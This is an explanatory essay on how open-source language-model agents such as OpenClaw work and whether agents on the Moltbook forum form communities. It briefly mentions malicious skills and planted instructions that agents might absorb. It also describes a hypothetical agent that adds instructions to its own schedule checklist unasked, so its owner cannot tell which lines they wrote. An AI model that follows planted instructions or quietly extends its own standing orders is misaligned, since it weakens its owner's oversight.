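# Open-source language-model agents: how they coordinate and whether they form communities

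## What is a language-model agent, and what would count as a community of agents?

A language-model agent is a computer program that works on a task by repeatedly prompting a large language model for the next step. The model itself only generates text that continues the text it is given. The software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model as more text. Open-source programs such as OpenClaw let anyone run an agent that keeps working between human messages. Since January 2026, such agents have also had their own forum, Moltbook, where humans can read but not post. Researchers soon wrote of agent communities and agent societies there. Whether those terms fit depends on how an agent works, who decides what it does, and what counts as a community.

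### The agent loop

Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is any function that the software offers to the model, such as a web search or a payment. Willison also quotes a vaguer definition from an OpenAI press pack, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which would also cover a nightly backup script.

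Suppose an owner, the person who configures an agent and pays for its model calls, types a request to put the due date of the electricity bill in the calendar. The software assembles a text, called the context, from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions and the owner's request, and sends it to the model. The model generates a request to search the mailbox for "electricity bill". The software runs the search and adds the subject lines of the three messages it finds to the context. With these in the context, the model generates a request to open the newest message, which gives the due date as 14 November. The model then generates a request to create a calendar entry, and the software creates it and adds a line to the context confirming success. Finally, the model generates a reply to the owner that contains no tool request, so the loop stops.

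The model produced each step from the text accumulated so far, without anyone having written a program for electricity bills. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the history every time. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, the software also has to manage what goes in. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this as part of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. An agent's "memory" consists mostly of notes that are saved and put back into the context later.

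In the loop, a bill, a web page and a post by another agent all reach the model in the same way, as text in its context, and any of them can change its next action. This is how agents on a forum can affect each other. Saying that an agent "reads" or "decides" is shorthand. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning about its simulated townspeople, comparing them to animated Disney characters, which are believable without any implication of genuine agency.

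### Model, framework and site

People talking about "an agent" tend not to distinguish the model, the framework and the site. The model generates text. The agent framework, such as OpenClaw, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, a schedule and message channels. The site, such as Moltbook, is where agents meet.

"Open source" describes code that anyone may read, run and alter. "Open weights" describes a model whose maker has published the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it on their own. A project can have either without the other. Park and colleagues published the code of their simulation, but their agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI keeps on its own machines. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) points out that the code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, is also public. This does not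 make the model it calls open. Strangers can therefore each install an open framework, inspect its code, and still send their agents' text to the same closed model.

This makes it hard to tell from a forum's posts alone why its agents write alike. Suppose ten agents each post a short poem about the sea at night, and the poems are strikingly similar. Different causes could produce the same ten posts. The agents may all run on one model that tends to write that poem whenever it writes a poem. A single owner may run all ten and have told them to write about the sea. Or the agents may have read each other's poems and taken up the theme.

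### Who decides: degrees of autonomy

An owner can order a specific act, such as "Post a poem about the sea", which leaves the agent to choose little beyond the wording. An owner can also give a standing instruction, such as "post something every morning". A timer then starts the agent and the model picks the subject, but a human has still chosen the activity. The agent has the most autonomy when the owner gives it a character and a general purpose and lets it choose among goals. It may then write a poem, answer a stranger or ignore the forum that day. One agent can act in all these ways within a week, so the degree of autonomy depends on the act much more than on the product.

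*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) draws the line in roughly the same place. An agent may take a high-level goal from its user and still count as autonomous, provided that it remains "the primary locus of decision-making". Algorithmic trading programs, by contrast, interact at scale and under shared rules, but they execute strategies that firms wrote in advance, so the members of any society there are the firms. By the same reasoning, ten agents posting poems dictated by their owner are one person with ten accounts. Lee and colleagues add that public traces from Moltbook do not show how far the agents' own decision-making drives what they post. A poem can look the same whether the owner ordered it or the agent chose to write it, so evidence about autonomy has to come from other sources, such as logs, prompts or the timing of posts.

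### Coordination, emergence, community

Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another, so that the joint result differs from what they would produce separately. To test for it, we can run the agents in isolation and compare the results. If ten agents on the same model all write poems about the sea on a forum, but would also do so in isolation, they did not coordinate. The same is true if one owner ordered all ten to write about the sea, since each would have obeyed alone. But if the agents all put a moon in the poem when isolated, and on the forum each avoids images that others have already used, they are coordinating. Coordination can also be designed, as when a developer writes a program in which one agent assigns a stanza to each of nine others.

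A group pattern is emergent if no designer, owner or prompt specified it and if it depends on interaction among the agents. This rules out poems that are alike only because the agents share a model, which would appear without any interaction, and poems that a prompt asked for. Poems that spread because agents read each other might be emergent, but someone has to check the instructions first, since a framework may tell every agent to pick up popular themes. A human may also have typed the poem that the other nine imitated. The causes can mix, since agents on one model may well imitate each other more readily than agents on ten different models. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary the model, the instructions and the agents' exposure to each other's poems one at a time, which is easy in a laboratory and nearly impossible on a public site.

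A community is a set of agents with repeated mutual interaction, lasting membership and shared practices that affect what members do. A group that lacks any of these is not a community. Ten agents that write poems and comment on each other's work once, without ever getting an answer, have no mutual interaction. If the accounts fall silent after a week, the group has no lasting membership. A habit of ending every poem with a line from the previous one counts as a shared practice only if it changes what a member writes, which a researcher could check by comparing a newcomer's poems before and after it joined. A community does not have to arise on its own; it can be set up deliberately, as when people found a club and write its rules.

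Network scientists use the word "community" in a much weaker sense. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) colour a map of Moltbook by "communities", meaning clusters that an algorithm finds by maximising modularity, the surplus of links inside groups over the number expected by chance. Ten agents that swap comments for one afternoon could form such a cluster. The map would show who commented on whom, but not whether any of them came back later.

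Lee and colleagues require more of a society: individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction. A team of a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent does not meet the first condition, because all three serve one goal and none has an interest it could pursue against the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system meets all four conditions. They may be right, but outsiders rarely see the private prompts that set agents' objectives and autonomy. The definition of community above requires less, and outsiders can check most of it against public records.

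### Simulated towns and bot networks before 2026

Park and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, built the town of Smallville in 2023. It was a simple video-game world with 25 agents, which they ran for two game days. Each agent had a memory stream, a running list in plain English of what it had done and perceived. Before a decision the software scored every memory:

$$score = \alpha_{1} \cdot recency + \alpha_{2} \cdot importance + \alpha_{3} \cdot relevance$$

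Each term ran from 0 to 1, and each weight α was 1. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved. The language model rated importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close a memory was in meaning to the current situation. The top-scoring memories went into the model's context. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the software had the model draw broader conclusions, which it added to the stream as new memories.

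The best-known result concerns a Valentine's Day party. At the start only one agent, Isabella, knew about it, and by the end 13 did. The number who knew of another agent's run for mayor rose from one to eight. For every agent that claimed to know, Park and colleagues found the dialogue in which it had heard the news, so the information spread through conversation and did not come from the model the agents share. Five of the twelve agents who heard about the party showed up at the right place and time. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to come.

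Humans wrote a paragraph for each agent describing its job, its family and its opinion of the neighbours. They also wrote Isabella's intention to give the party, the mayoral candidacy, and the crush that led one guest to invite another. A user could also speak to an agent as its "inner voice", and one agent stood for election after being told to in this way. The party was therefore a human's idea, but how the invitations spread and who attended came out of the agents' conversations. This is coordination, and it is modestly emergent, but the case for community is weak. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs. However, knowing of someone is only slight evidence of community, the researchers had fixed the membership, and two days are too short for lasting practices to form. Park and colleagues also suspected that the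 model's training had made the agents overly cooperative with one another, so some of the sociability may come from the shared model.

Chirper, a Twitter-style site that opened in April 2023, applied the idea outside the laboratory. A human writes a short description of a character and can then only watch what the agent does. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), the site soon had more than 45,000 accounts, all running on ChatGPT under a fixed set of prompts. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the site used a pool of different models during the period the paper covers. Zhu, He and colleagues counted over 65,000 agents and 7.7 million posts in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (2025). At each step, the platform asks an agent to choose an action from a menu the company wrote, such as posting, replying, liking, following or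 searching.

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examines the question of the ten poems using a year of data from 32,000 agents on Chirper. The agents' posts drifted away from their human-written descriptions, and agents linked by a follow became about six times as similar to each other within a year. Some of the similarity was there from the start, because agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent. But similarity also grew among 4,805 agents that had no description, so the owner's text cannot explain the growth.

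That is consistent with mutual influence, but both groups consist of agents with links to each other. If the platform changed its models, or one topic spread across the whole site, connected agents would grow alike without having read each other. Hashemi and Macy call the work descriptive and write that a causal claim would need an experiment. They also trained a classifier to predict whether an agent's posts leaned for or against humans. Using only the agent's description, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 80.1. Adding what the agent's neighbours posted and thought raised this to 83.3, and the same addition raised the score for political leaning from 64.2 to 69.2. Because agents choose similar neighbours, not all of the gain comes from influence.

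The most ambitious claims came from Altera, a company that placed between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes progress towards "AI civilizations", with professions, taxes and a religion. The evidence is strongest for the professions. Thirty agents with identical personalities and a common goal, to survive and build an efficient village, took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard within 20 minutes. When the team removed the module that let agents infer each other's intentions, the roles became uniform and stopped persisting. This experiment comes close to the isolation test, and the division of labour passes it reasonably well. But the experimenters wrote the common goal, and it influenced which roles emerged. Villages with a martial goal produced strategists, and villages with an artistic goal produced curators.

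The experimenters scripted far more of the politics. They set a 20% tax and a timetable for feedback and voting, and created three influencer agents with fixed opinions and an election manager to draft the amendments. When the influencers opposed the tax, the 25 voters cut the rate, and payments fell from 20% of an agent's goods to 9%. When the constitution could not change, payments did not change either, whatever the influencers said. So the agents followed the written law, and peers influenced them mainly through the vote. For the religion, the experimenters created 20 priests with a strong drive to convert others. They counted any agent that uttered "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert, so an agent that used either term to reject the religion would also have counted.

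Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can work within existing social structures, but that the simulation cannot show democracy or money arising from nothing, because the underlying models learned from human writing. The same limit applies to any group of language-model agents.

Researchers ran all the agents in Smallville and Minecraft, and the platform ran all those on Chirper, regardless of who had written their descriptions. But each OpenClaw agent has its own owner, who controls it and chooses its model, instructions and tools.

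## How does an OpenClaw agent act without step-by-step instructions?

A language model runs only when a program calls it, and it retains nothing after the call ends. OpenClaw compensates with a timer that starts the model even when no human has sent a message, and a folder of text files that it loads back into the model's context. Most of an OpenClaw agent's apparent initiative depends on the timer and the files, and the owner can change both.

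### The Gateway, the channels and the model

An OpenClaw installation is built around the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one Gateway per machine maintains all the connections to chat services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The owner messages the agent through one of these services. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which let the agent use their cameras, record their screens or look up their location.

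The Gateway usually sends the context to an outside model provider, which charges by the token, a unit of text that averages about four characters in English. An owner who runs an open-weights model locally does not pay by the token.

When the owner sends a request on Telegram, the Gateway finds the session it belongs to. A session is a continuing conversation with its own transcript. The Gateway then runs the agent loop with the text files and the transcript in the context, and sends the final reply back to Telegram. Each agent has a main session for private conversation with its owner, separate from any group chats.

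The scheduler also runs in the Gateway process, "not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*. Between turns, the agent consists of some files and a program that will call a model at the next message or scheduled time, so it is not waiting or thinking. If the owner shuts down the Gateway, the agent stops acting.

### The workspace files

The text files are in a folder called the workspace. The table is based on OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, except for HEARTBEAT.md, which is from earlier versions.

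| File | What it holds | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Character, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Start of every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, within a budget of 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Start of the main, private session only |
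| Daily notes, one file per date | Observations and running detail | Today's and yesterday's when the owner starts a new session; older ones through search |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for turns that the timer starts | Each of those turns, in versions from early 2026 |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | Instructions for the agent's first run | Once, in a brand-new workspace |

During the first run, the agent also fills in a small file with its name, its "vibe" and an emoji. After that, BOOTSTRAP.md is no longer needed and is removed from the workspace.

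SOUL.md matters more for behaviour on a forum than its length suggests. *How AI Agents Remember* (2026), a blog post by an OpenClaw owner, includes part of one such file, with the lines "Have opinions. You're allowed to disagree, prefer things, find stuff amusing." With these general instructions, an agent can contradict a stranger's agent without anyone ordering that particular reply.

Bau Lab, a research group, ran several such agents on rented virtual machines. Its *OpenClaw AI Agents* credits these files with giving a model "persistent identity, memory, and capabilities without hard-coding any of it". This is fair, though only text persists. If two people copied one workspace and connected it to different models, their agents would have the same name and recollections but quite possibly different habits.

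### One heartbeat, step by step

A heartbeat is a timer that starts a new agent turn at intervals without a human message. OpenClaw's developers reworked the mechanism several times during 2026. In April, when OpenClaw still kept the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, a heartbeat went like this:

1. The timer fires. The default interval was 30 minutes, or an hour if the owner had connected to Anthropic's models with a login or token.
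2. The Gateway checks whether to call the model at all. It skips the turn outside any active hours that the owner has set, and puts it off if the agent is busy. It also skips the turn if HEARTBEAT.md exists but contains only headings and blank lines.
3. The Gateway sends a fixed prompt, in the same form as a message from the owner. The April prompt told the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md if it existed and "Follow it strictly". It continued: "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats."
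4. The model works through the checklist with its tools. OpenClaw's sample checklist has it scan the inboxes for anything urgent and, if nothing else is pending in the daytime, check in briefly with the owner.
5. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with the code HEARTBEAT_OK. The Gateway removes the code and discards the reply, provided that no more than 300 characters are left. Any other reply counts as an alert.
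6. If the agent is to keep something for later, it has to write it to a file, which takes another tool request. The heartbeat does not ensure this. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the default heartbeat prompt performs no memory maintenance, so the instruction to take notes has to come from elsewhere, such as AGENTS.md.

In April, OpenClaw delivered the alert from step 5 to a chat only if the owner had named a destination. The turn ran either way, including any actions the agent took. By October, OpenClaw sent the alert to the owner as a direct message by default.

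The default prompt also changed between January and October, which affects comparisons of agents from different months. The version of 9 January, in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), instructed the agent to "Consider outstanding tasks" and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. An agent that asked its owner that month how the day was going may have been following that prompt. The April prompt had dropped both phrases, although the documentation still explained them and described the prompt as "intentionally broad". On 12 October, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described the prompt as "intentionally narrow". The prompt now instructed the agent to follow its checklist, leave recurring work to separate scheduled jobs, and otherwise answer NO_REPLY. The same model with the same SOUL.md would probably have shown more initiative in January than in October.

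By 24 November OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, existing heartbeats become ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own prompt and private notes in a database. OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md at runtime. Setup now creates one job named "Proactive check", which keeps the old 30-minute interval unless the model provider supplies a different starting interval. The owner can edit or delete this job, and OpenClaw does not recreate it after deletion.

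### What the agent still knows on Friday

OpenClaw's documentation states, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk; there is no hidden state." But saving something to disk does not put it in the model's context. Suppose that on Tuesday one agent promises another that it will comment on the other's new poem on Friday. The promise will stay in the session's transcript, and the model will see it as long as that conversation continues and fits in the context.

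If the owner starts a new session on Friday, whether OpenClaw loads the promise depends on where the agent wrote it down. OpenClaw loads the notes for Thursday and Friday, so the agent will find a promise in Tuesday's note only if something prompts it to search. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md at the start of a private session but not in a group chat, and it truncates the copy it gives the model if the file exceeds its size limit. The safest place for the promise is a scheduled job for Friday, because then the agent does not have to remember it.

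Long conversations also lose detail through compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces older turns with a summary as the transcript approaches the model's limit. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the built-in process starts at 750,000 tokens for a model that can take in a million. The model that writes the summary receives at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens, so the summary of a conversation that long is based on roughly a twentieth of it.

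OpenClaw divides those 160,000 characters by a fixed rule. Half go to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the oldest messages, and the rest to samples from in between. OpenClaw also cuts a long tool result to 2,000 characters, taken from its beginning and end. A forum thread normally reaches the model as a tool result, so the middle of a long discussion with other agents is among the first things cut, while the owner's requests have a reserved share. This is sensible for an assistant, but it makes it harder for an agent to take part in a community, where it needs to remember what the others said.

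The full transcript stays on disk, and the agent may be able to search it. Before compaction, OpenClaw also runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save what matters. A background process called "dreaming" scores recent material and moves the best of it into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw links this design to the Smallville research, whose agents drew conclusions from their memories in a similar way. Dreaming never promotes material that OpenClaw classes as untrusted, which presumably includes much of what strangers' agents post. This should protect the agent from planted instructions, but it also makes the agent less likely to form lasting memories of an acquaintance.

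These rules come from the November 2026 documentation. Agents that joined Moltbook in January ran on earlier code, and their memory may have worked less well or just differently.

### Twenty-four hours of one agent

An agent on the default 30-minute interval wakes at most 48 times a day. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens. A heartbeat in a fresh session uses about 2,000 to 5,000. The table assumes one model call per wake and a price of $5 per million input tokens. Prices differ widely between models, and the costs scale with them.

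| Setting | Wakes per day | Tokens per wake | Tokens per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, every 30 minutes | 48 | 100,000 | 4.8 million | $24 |
| Full history, 08:00 to 24:00 only | 32 | 100,000 | 3.2 million | $16 |
| Full history, every hour | 24 | 100,000 | 2.4 million | $12 |
| Fresh session, every 30 minutes | 48 | 2,000–5,000 | 96,000–240,000 | $0.48–$1.20 |

At the top rate, an agent that reports nothing all day costs about $720 a month. The table excludes the text the model generates, which is short when the agent has nothing to report. It also excludes the extra calls the agent makes when it has work to do, each of which resends the history. If four of the 48 daily wakes take five calls each, the agent makes 64 calls a day, which cost $32 with full history. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which can lower the bill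 considerably.

Owners therefore have a strong reason to choose fresh sessions, but those leave out the recent conversation. Another setting that lowers the cost of heartbeats, "light context", also skips the workspace files. With both settings on, the agent wakes with its checklist but without SOUL.md or MEMORY.md. If it then posts on a forum, the model writing the post has almost none of the character its owner gave it.

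Suppose an agent runs the April version, and its owner has written two lines in HEARTBEAT.md, one with an instruction to flag urgent mail and the other with an instruction to visit a forum for agents and reply where it has something to add. SOUL.md includes an instruction to have opinions. On 44 of its 48 wakes that day, the agent finds nothing to do. The rest of the day goes as follows.

At 08:00 the agent finds a reminder for the electricity bill and alerts its owner. The owner's checklist includes looking for urgent mail, and the model judged this message urgent. At 11:30 the agent comments on another agent's poem about the sea and calls the ending weak. The checklist includes visiting the forum, and SOUL.md contains encouragement to disagree, but the model chose the poem and the criticism. At 14:10 the agent moves a dentist's appointment because its owner directly ordered it to on Telegram,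 so the timer plays no part in this action.

At 17:00 the agent, without being asked, adds a reminder to HEARTBEAT.md to look for an answer from the poet. It can do this because OpenClaw treats the checklist as an ordinary file that the agent can edit. At 17:30 the timer fires again, and the agent receives a prompt to follow the file strictly. It finds the new line, looks for the answer and replies to it.

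The last reply is the hardest to trace. Like the alert about the bill, it follows a written instruction, but the agent wrote this one itself half an hour earlier, and a plain text file doesn't show which lines came from the owner.

### How autonomous is this?

Agents like this one are autonomous in the sense that nobody approves each act. The owner was not there when the agent criticised the poem and might never hear of it. But the agent did not choose to spend its day on a forum. The owner set or accepted the schedule and wrote the standing instructions, and the model chose what to do within them.

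The owner may have written very little of what directs the agent. OpenClaw's developers set the default interval and prompt, and they also supplied the *HEARTBEAT.md template*, which contained only comments and advised keeping the file empty to avoid the cost of the calls. If the owner left the template unchanged, the agent got no scheduled turns. If the file was missing, the timer still called the model, which decided what to do. Deleting the file therefore gave the agent more freedom than leaving it empty, and few owners are likely to have known this.

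An agent can also schedule some of its own future wakes, since the October prompt instructed it to create or change recurring tasks with the scheduling tool. After a few weeks, the list of jobs may include some that the owner asked for and some that the agent added. The newer code is meant to keep track of who is responsible for what. OpenClaw's *Session tools*, for instance, treats the author of a message, the authority under which a run acts and any approval as separate facts. These records help the owner, but outsiders can see at most when the posts appear.

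Lee and colleagues test whether the agent is the main decision-maker. The same installation could pass or fail this test depending on the contents of one text file, the agent's checklist. An agent with twenty detailed lines in its checklist is close to an ordinary scheduled program that can write well, whereas the model makes nearly every decision if the checklist has only one line such as "do something interesting".

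Hermes Agent, an open-source framework from the company Nous Research, has much the same architecture as OpenClaw but separates a person's instructions from a developer's defaults more clearly. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes a long-running gateway that connects the agent to more than 20 messaging platforms. To start a heartbeat, the owner types a command with the interval and the prompt. The shortest interval is one minute, and each session can have only one heartbeat. When a heartbeat wakes the agent, its instruction therefore comes from what a person typed in that conversation, not from a developer's default.

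Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends using the heartbeat to watch something in a conversation whose context the agent needs. For self-contained work, it recommends scheduled jobs, which run in a fresh session each time and have no limit on their number. OpenClaw's November design is similar, since its scheduled jobs can run in an existing conversation or a fresh session.

Hermes also keeps character and memory in text files, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that it assembles them when a session starts. If the owner edits SOUL.md mid-conversation, the agent keeps its old character until the next session. The two frameworks are similar enough for an agent to move between them. During setup, Hermes looks for an existing OpenClaw folder and offers to import it. Nous Research supplies a script that copies SOUL.md unchanged and converts MEMORY.md and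 USER.md into Hermes's own memory entries. The agent keeps its character and memories, but a different program controls when it wakes and what it is told on waking.

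## What does open-source code add?

Nous Research did not need OpenClaw's permission to write its import script, and it hardly needed the source code, because an OpenClaw agent's character and memory are plain text files in a known folder. People often credit open source with effects that a common file format or a free program could have produced on its own.

*Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a retrospective from the Spanish technology site Xataka, attributes OpenClaw's success to its being free and open source. Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus already offered agents when OpenClaw appeared, but they cost money. Price and openness are separate explanations, though, and better models are a third. Willison (2026) took the bots on Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months. Nobody has released the same agent on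 the same model in both an open and a closed version, so there is no direct test. But we can ask whether a closed product could also have delivered each thing that open code allowed.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for sending and answering WhatsApp messages. Willison traced the later names through the project's Git history, the public record of every change to its files. The program became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Anthropic's trademark complaints prompted the change to Moltbot, but Steinberger disliked the sound of that name and dropped it after three days. Moltbook opened during those three days and was named after Moltbot.

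In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that this did not excite him. The OpenClaw Foundation, an American non-profit, followed in July. It keeps the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, even in a closed-source product.

According to OpenClaw, the University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and he also leads a team at OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. The foundation calls itself neutral ground, but the project depends heavily on one OpenAI employee. If contributors lost confidence in him, they could continue with their own copy under the licence.

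OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August, after nearly seven weeks without a release. Before that, the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. OpenClaw reports that version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. The update simplified installation and added shared sessions, in which several people can work with the same agent.

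### What the adoption figures count

The January star count below comes from *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), the February count from a later post by Willison, and the March count from OpenClaw's page on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The figures for ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026).

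| Date in 2026 | Measure | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | GitHub stars | 114,000 |
| 15 February | GitHub stars | 196,000 |
| 2 March | GitHub stars | 247,000 |
| 2 March | Copies of the code on GitHub ("forks") | 47,700 |
| 20 March | Skills on ClawHub (reconstructed later) | 33,399 |
| 22 June | Skills on ClawHub | 65,175 |
| 14 July | Skills on ClawHub | 68,096 |

GitHub stars show when OpenClaw became famous, but not how many people used it. A star is one click by someone with a GitHub account. It can be a bookmark or a compliment, and it remains after the person loses interest. Willison, who reported the 114,000 stars, wrote in the same post that he had not been brave enough to install the program. Someone can also run ten agents without starring the project.

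The number of skills shows the course of the boom, though it is not a measure of users either. Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the skills visible in June dated from March and April. Monthly changes to OpenClaw's own code rose from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May, then fell to 7,124 in June. The fall may have been brief, given how much work went into version 2.0.

Installations would be a better measure, but the records are poor. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) reports more than 150,000 skill installations in ClawHub's first three months. The true number is probably higher, because ClawHub's installation tool reports an installation only if the user is logged in and has left reporting on. In its July announcement, OpenClaw claims "4.5 million new claws being born every week" but does not define a claw. If each were a new owner, OpenClaw would gain over 100 million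 owners in six months, which is not credible, so the figure can't be used as a count of people. It may be a count of sessions or temporary installations.

### One skill, from its author to a stranger's agent

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do something. The only file it must contain is SKILL.md. Suppose an owner wants other people's agents to handle bills as theirs does. The file could look like this:

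```
---
name: bill-reminder
description: Find unpaid bills in the mailbox and add their due dates to the calendar.
version: 1.0.0
metadata: {"openclaw": {"requires": {"env": ["MAIL_PASSWORD"], "bins": ["curl"]}}}
---
1. Search the last 30 days of mail for bills.
2. Open each one and find the amount and the due date.
3. Add a calendar entry two days before the due date.
4. If there is no due date, ask the owner. Do not guess.
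```

The lines between the dashes describe the skill to the software. This one needs a mail password and curl, a common program for fetching data over the internet. The rest is ordinary English for the model. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, everything on ClawHub carries a licence that lets anyone alter and redistribute it without naming the author, and nobody can charge for a skill. It reaches another owner's agent as follows:

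1. The author publishes the folder with one command. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* describes the registry as open to anyone, provided that their GitHub account is old enough.
2. ClawHub stores the folder as a permanent version and scans it. If the skill used a password that its first lines did not declare, the scan would flag the mismatch.
3. ClawHub lists the skill on a public page with its files, version history, downloads and scan results.
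4. A second owner installs it with another command, which copies the folder into their agent's workspace.
5. When the next session starts, OpenClaw checks that the machine has curl and the password. If so, it adds the skill's name, description and location to the context.
6. When the second owner mentions a bill, the model can open the file and follow the steps.
7. If the author publishes a new version, the second owner can fetch it with an update command.

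Adding only a short entry in step 5 saves money. By the formula in OpenClaw's *Skills*, the entry for this skill takes about 60 tokens. But a hundred similar skills would add about 6,000 tokens to every model call, which is more than OpenClaw's estimate for a heartbeat in a fresh session.

The second owner can change "two days" to "a week" without knowing how to program. Malicious skills are just as easy to write, because a harmful instruction is also a sentence in a text file.

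Few skills reach thousands of people. Hu and colleagues found that most had 30 to 60 downloads and fewer than 10% had more than 1,000. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, the top 10% of skills accounted for 47% of all downloads, and 78% of skills had no stars or comments. Download counts are also easy to inflate. In January, a researcher faked 4,000 downloads of their own skill.

None of this requires the agent's code to be open. Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a closed product, published the idea as Claude Skills in October 2025, a month before Warelay. ClawHub's *Agent Skills* lists more than 35 products that support the format, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Users of any of these products could install the bill reminder, perhaps after adjusting the OpenClaw-specific line. Skills spread because many programs read the same kind of file and sharing one is free.

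### Altering the program

In China, developers connected OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models and to domestic messaging apps. Tencent and Z.ai announced services built on OpenClaw, and Xataka reported that Xiaomi did too. By March, people were queuing in Shenzhen to have it installed. That month, the government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments announced support for an industry around it.

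Chinese users also developed somewhat different uses for it. Hu and colleagues grouped 17,499 English and 3,882 Chinese skills by their titles and summaries. The English skills tended to be general technical components, such as browser automation or memory. The Chinese ones more often served a particular purpose, such as making videos or running social media accounts.

OpenClaw's licence allowed Tencent and Xiaomi to build their own products on it without negotiating with anyone. Two American companies did the same. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's open models, and Microsoft built its Scout agents partly on OpenClaw's code. Tencent also contributes to the original project by paying full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and on ClawHub. Connecting a new messaging app, by contrast, does not necessarily require open code, since a closed program can accept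 plugins.

NanoClaw probably did not depend on OpenClaw's code being open. Its core has only about 4,000 lines, so it is presumably a new implementation rather than an edited copy of OpenClaw, and a closed OpenClaw could have inspired it just as well. NanoClaw's own openness did matter to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whom Willison quotes. Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw but liked NanoClaw because its core is short enough for one person to read, so he could check what the program did before trusting it. NanoClaw also runs everything in containers, which are closed-off environments that limit what an agent can reach on the machine.

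Researchers benefit from open code in the same way, because they can look up the default prompts. But they depend on more than the code. While Xiong and Zhang were working on their study, ClawHub's public Git history and the text of its comments became unavailable.

### Changing the model, and who can refuse an agent

Owners can set up OpenClaw 2.0 with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, a paid account with another model provider or a model on their own machine. If one company raises its prices or blocks OpenClaw, they can connect the same workspace to another model. Xataka reports that Anthropic did bar owners from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, although the August release again listed such subscriptions as a setup option.

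A closed program could offer the same choice of models, but a company that sells its own models has little reason to. For example, Claude Duet, the always-on agent that Anthropic introduced in autumn 2026, runs on Claude Opus 5.5. Open code lets other people add a rival model even if the original developer objects. But many OpenClaw agents use closed models. Running a good model at home requires expensive hardware, so most owners probably still depend on a company that can end their access.

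Nobody has to approve a new OpenClaw agent before it runs. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet was available only to paying subscribers in the United States, through a waitlist. Duet also asks for approval before sending a message. If that rule covers forum posts, a Duet agent could not have criticised the poem about the sea while its owner was away.

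OpenClaw agents are free from gatekeepers on their owners' machines, but much less so on the sites where agents meet. ClawHub's moderators can hide skills and ban accounts. Moltbook is a company's site, which Meta later bought, and its operator decides who may post.

### What closed products can do

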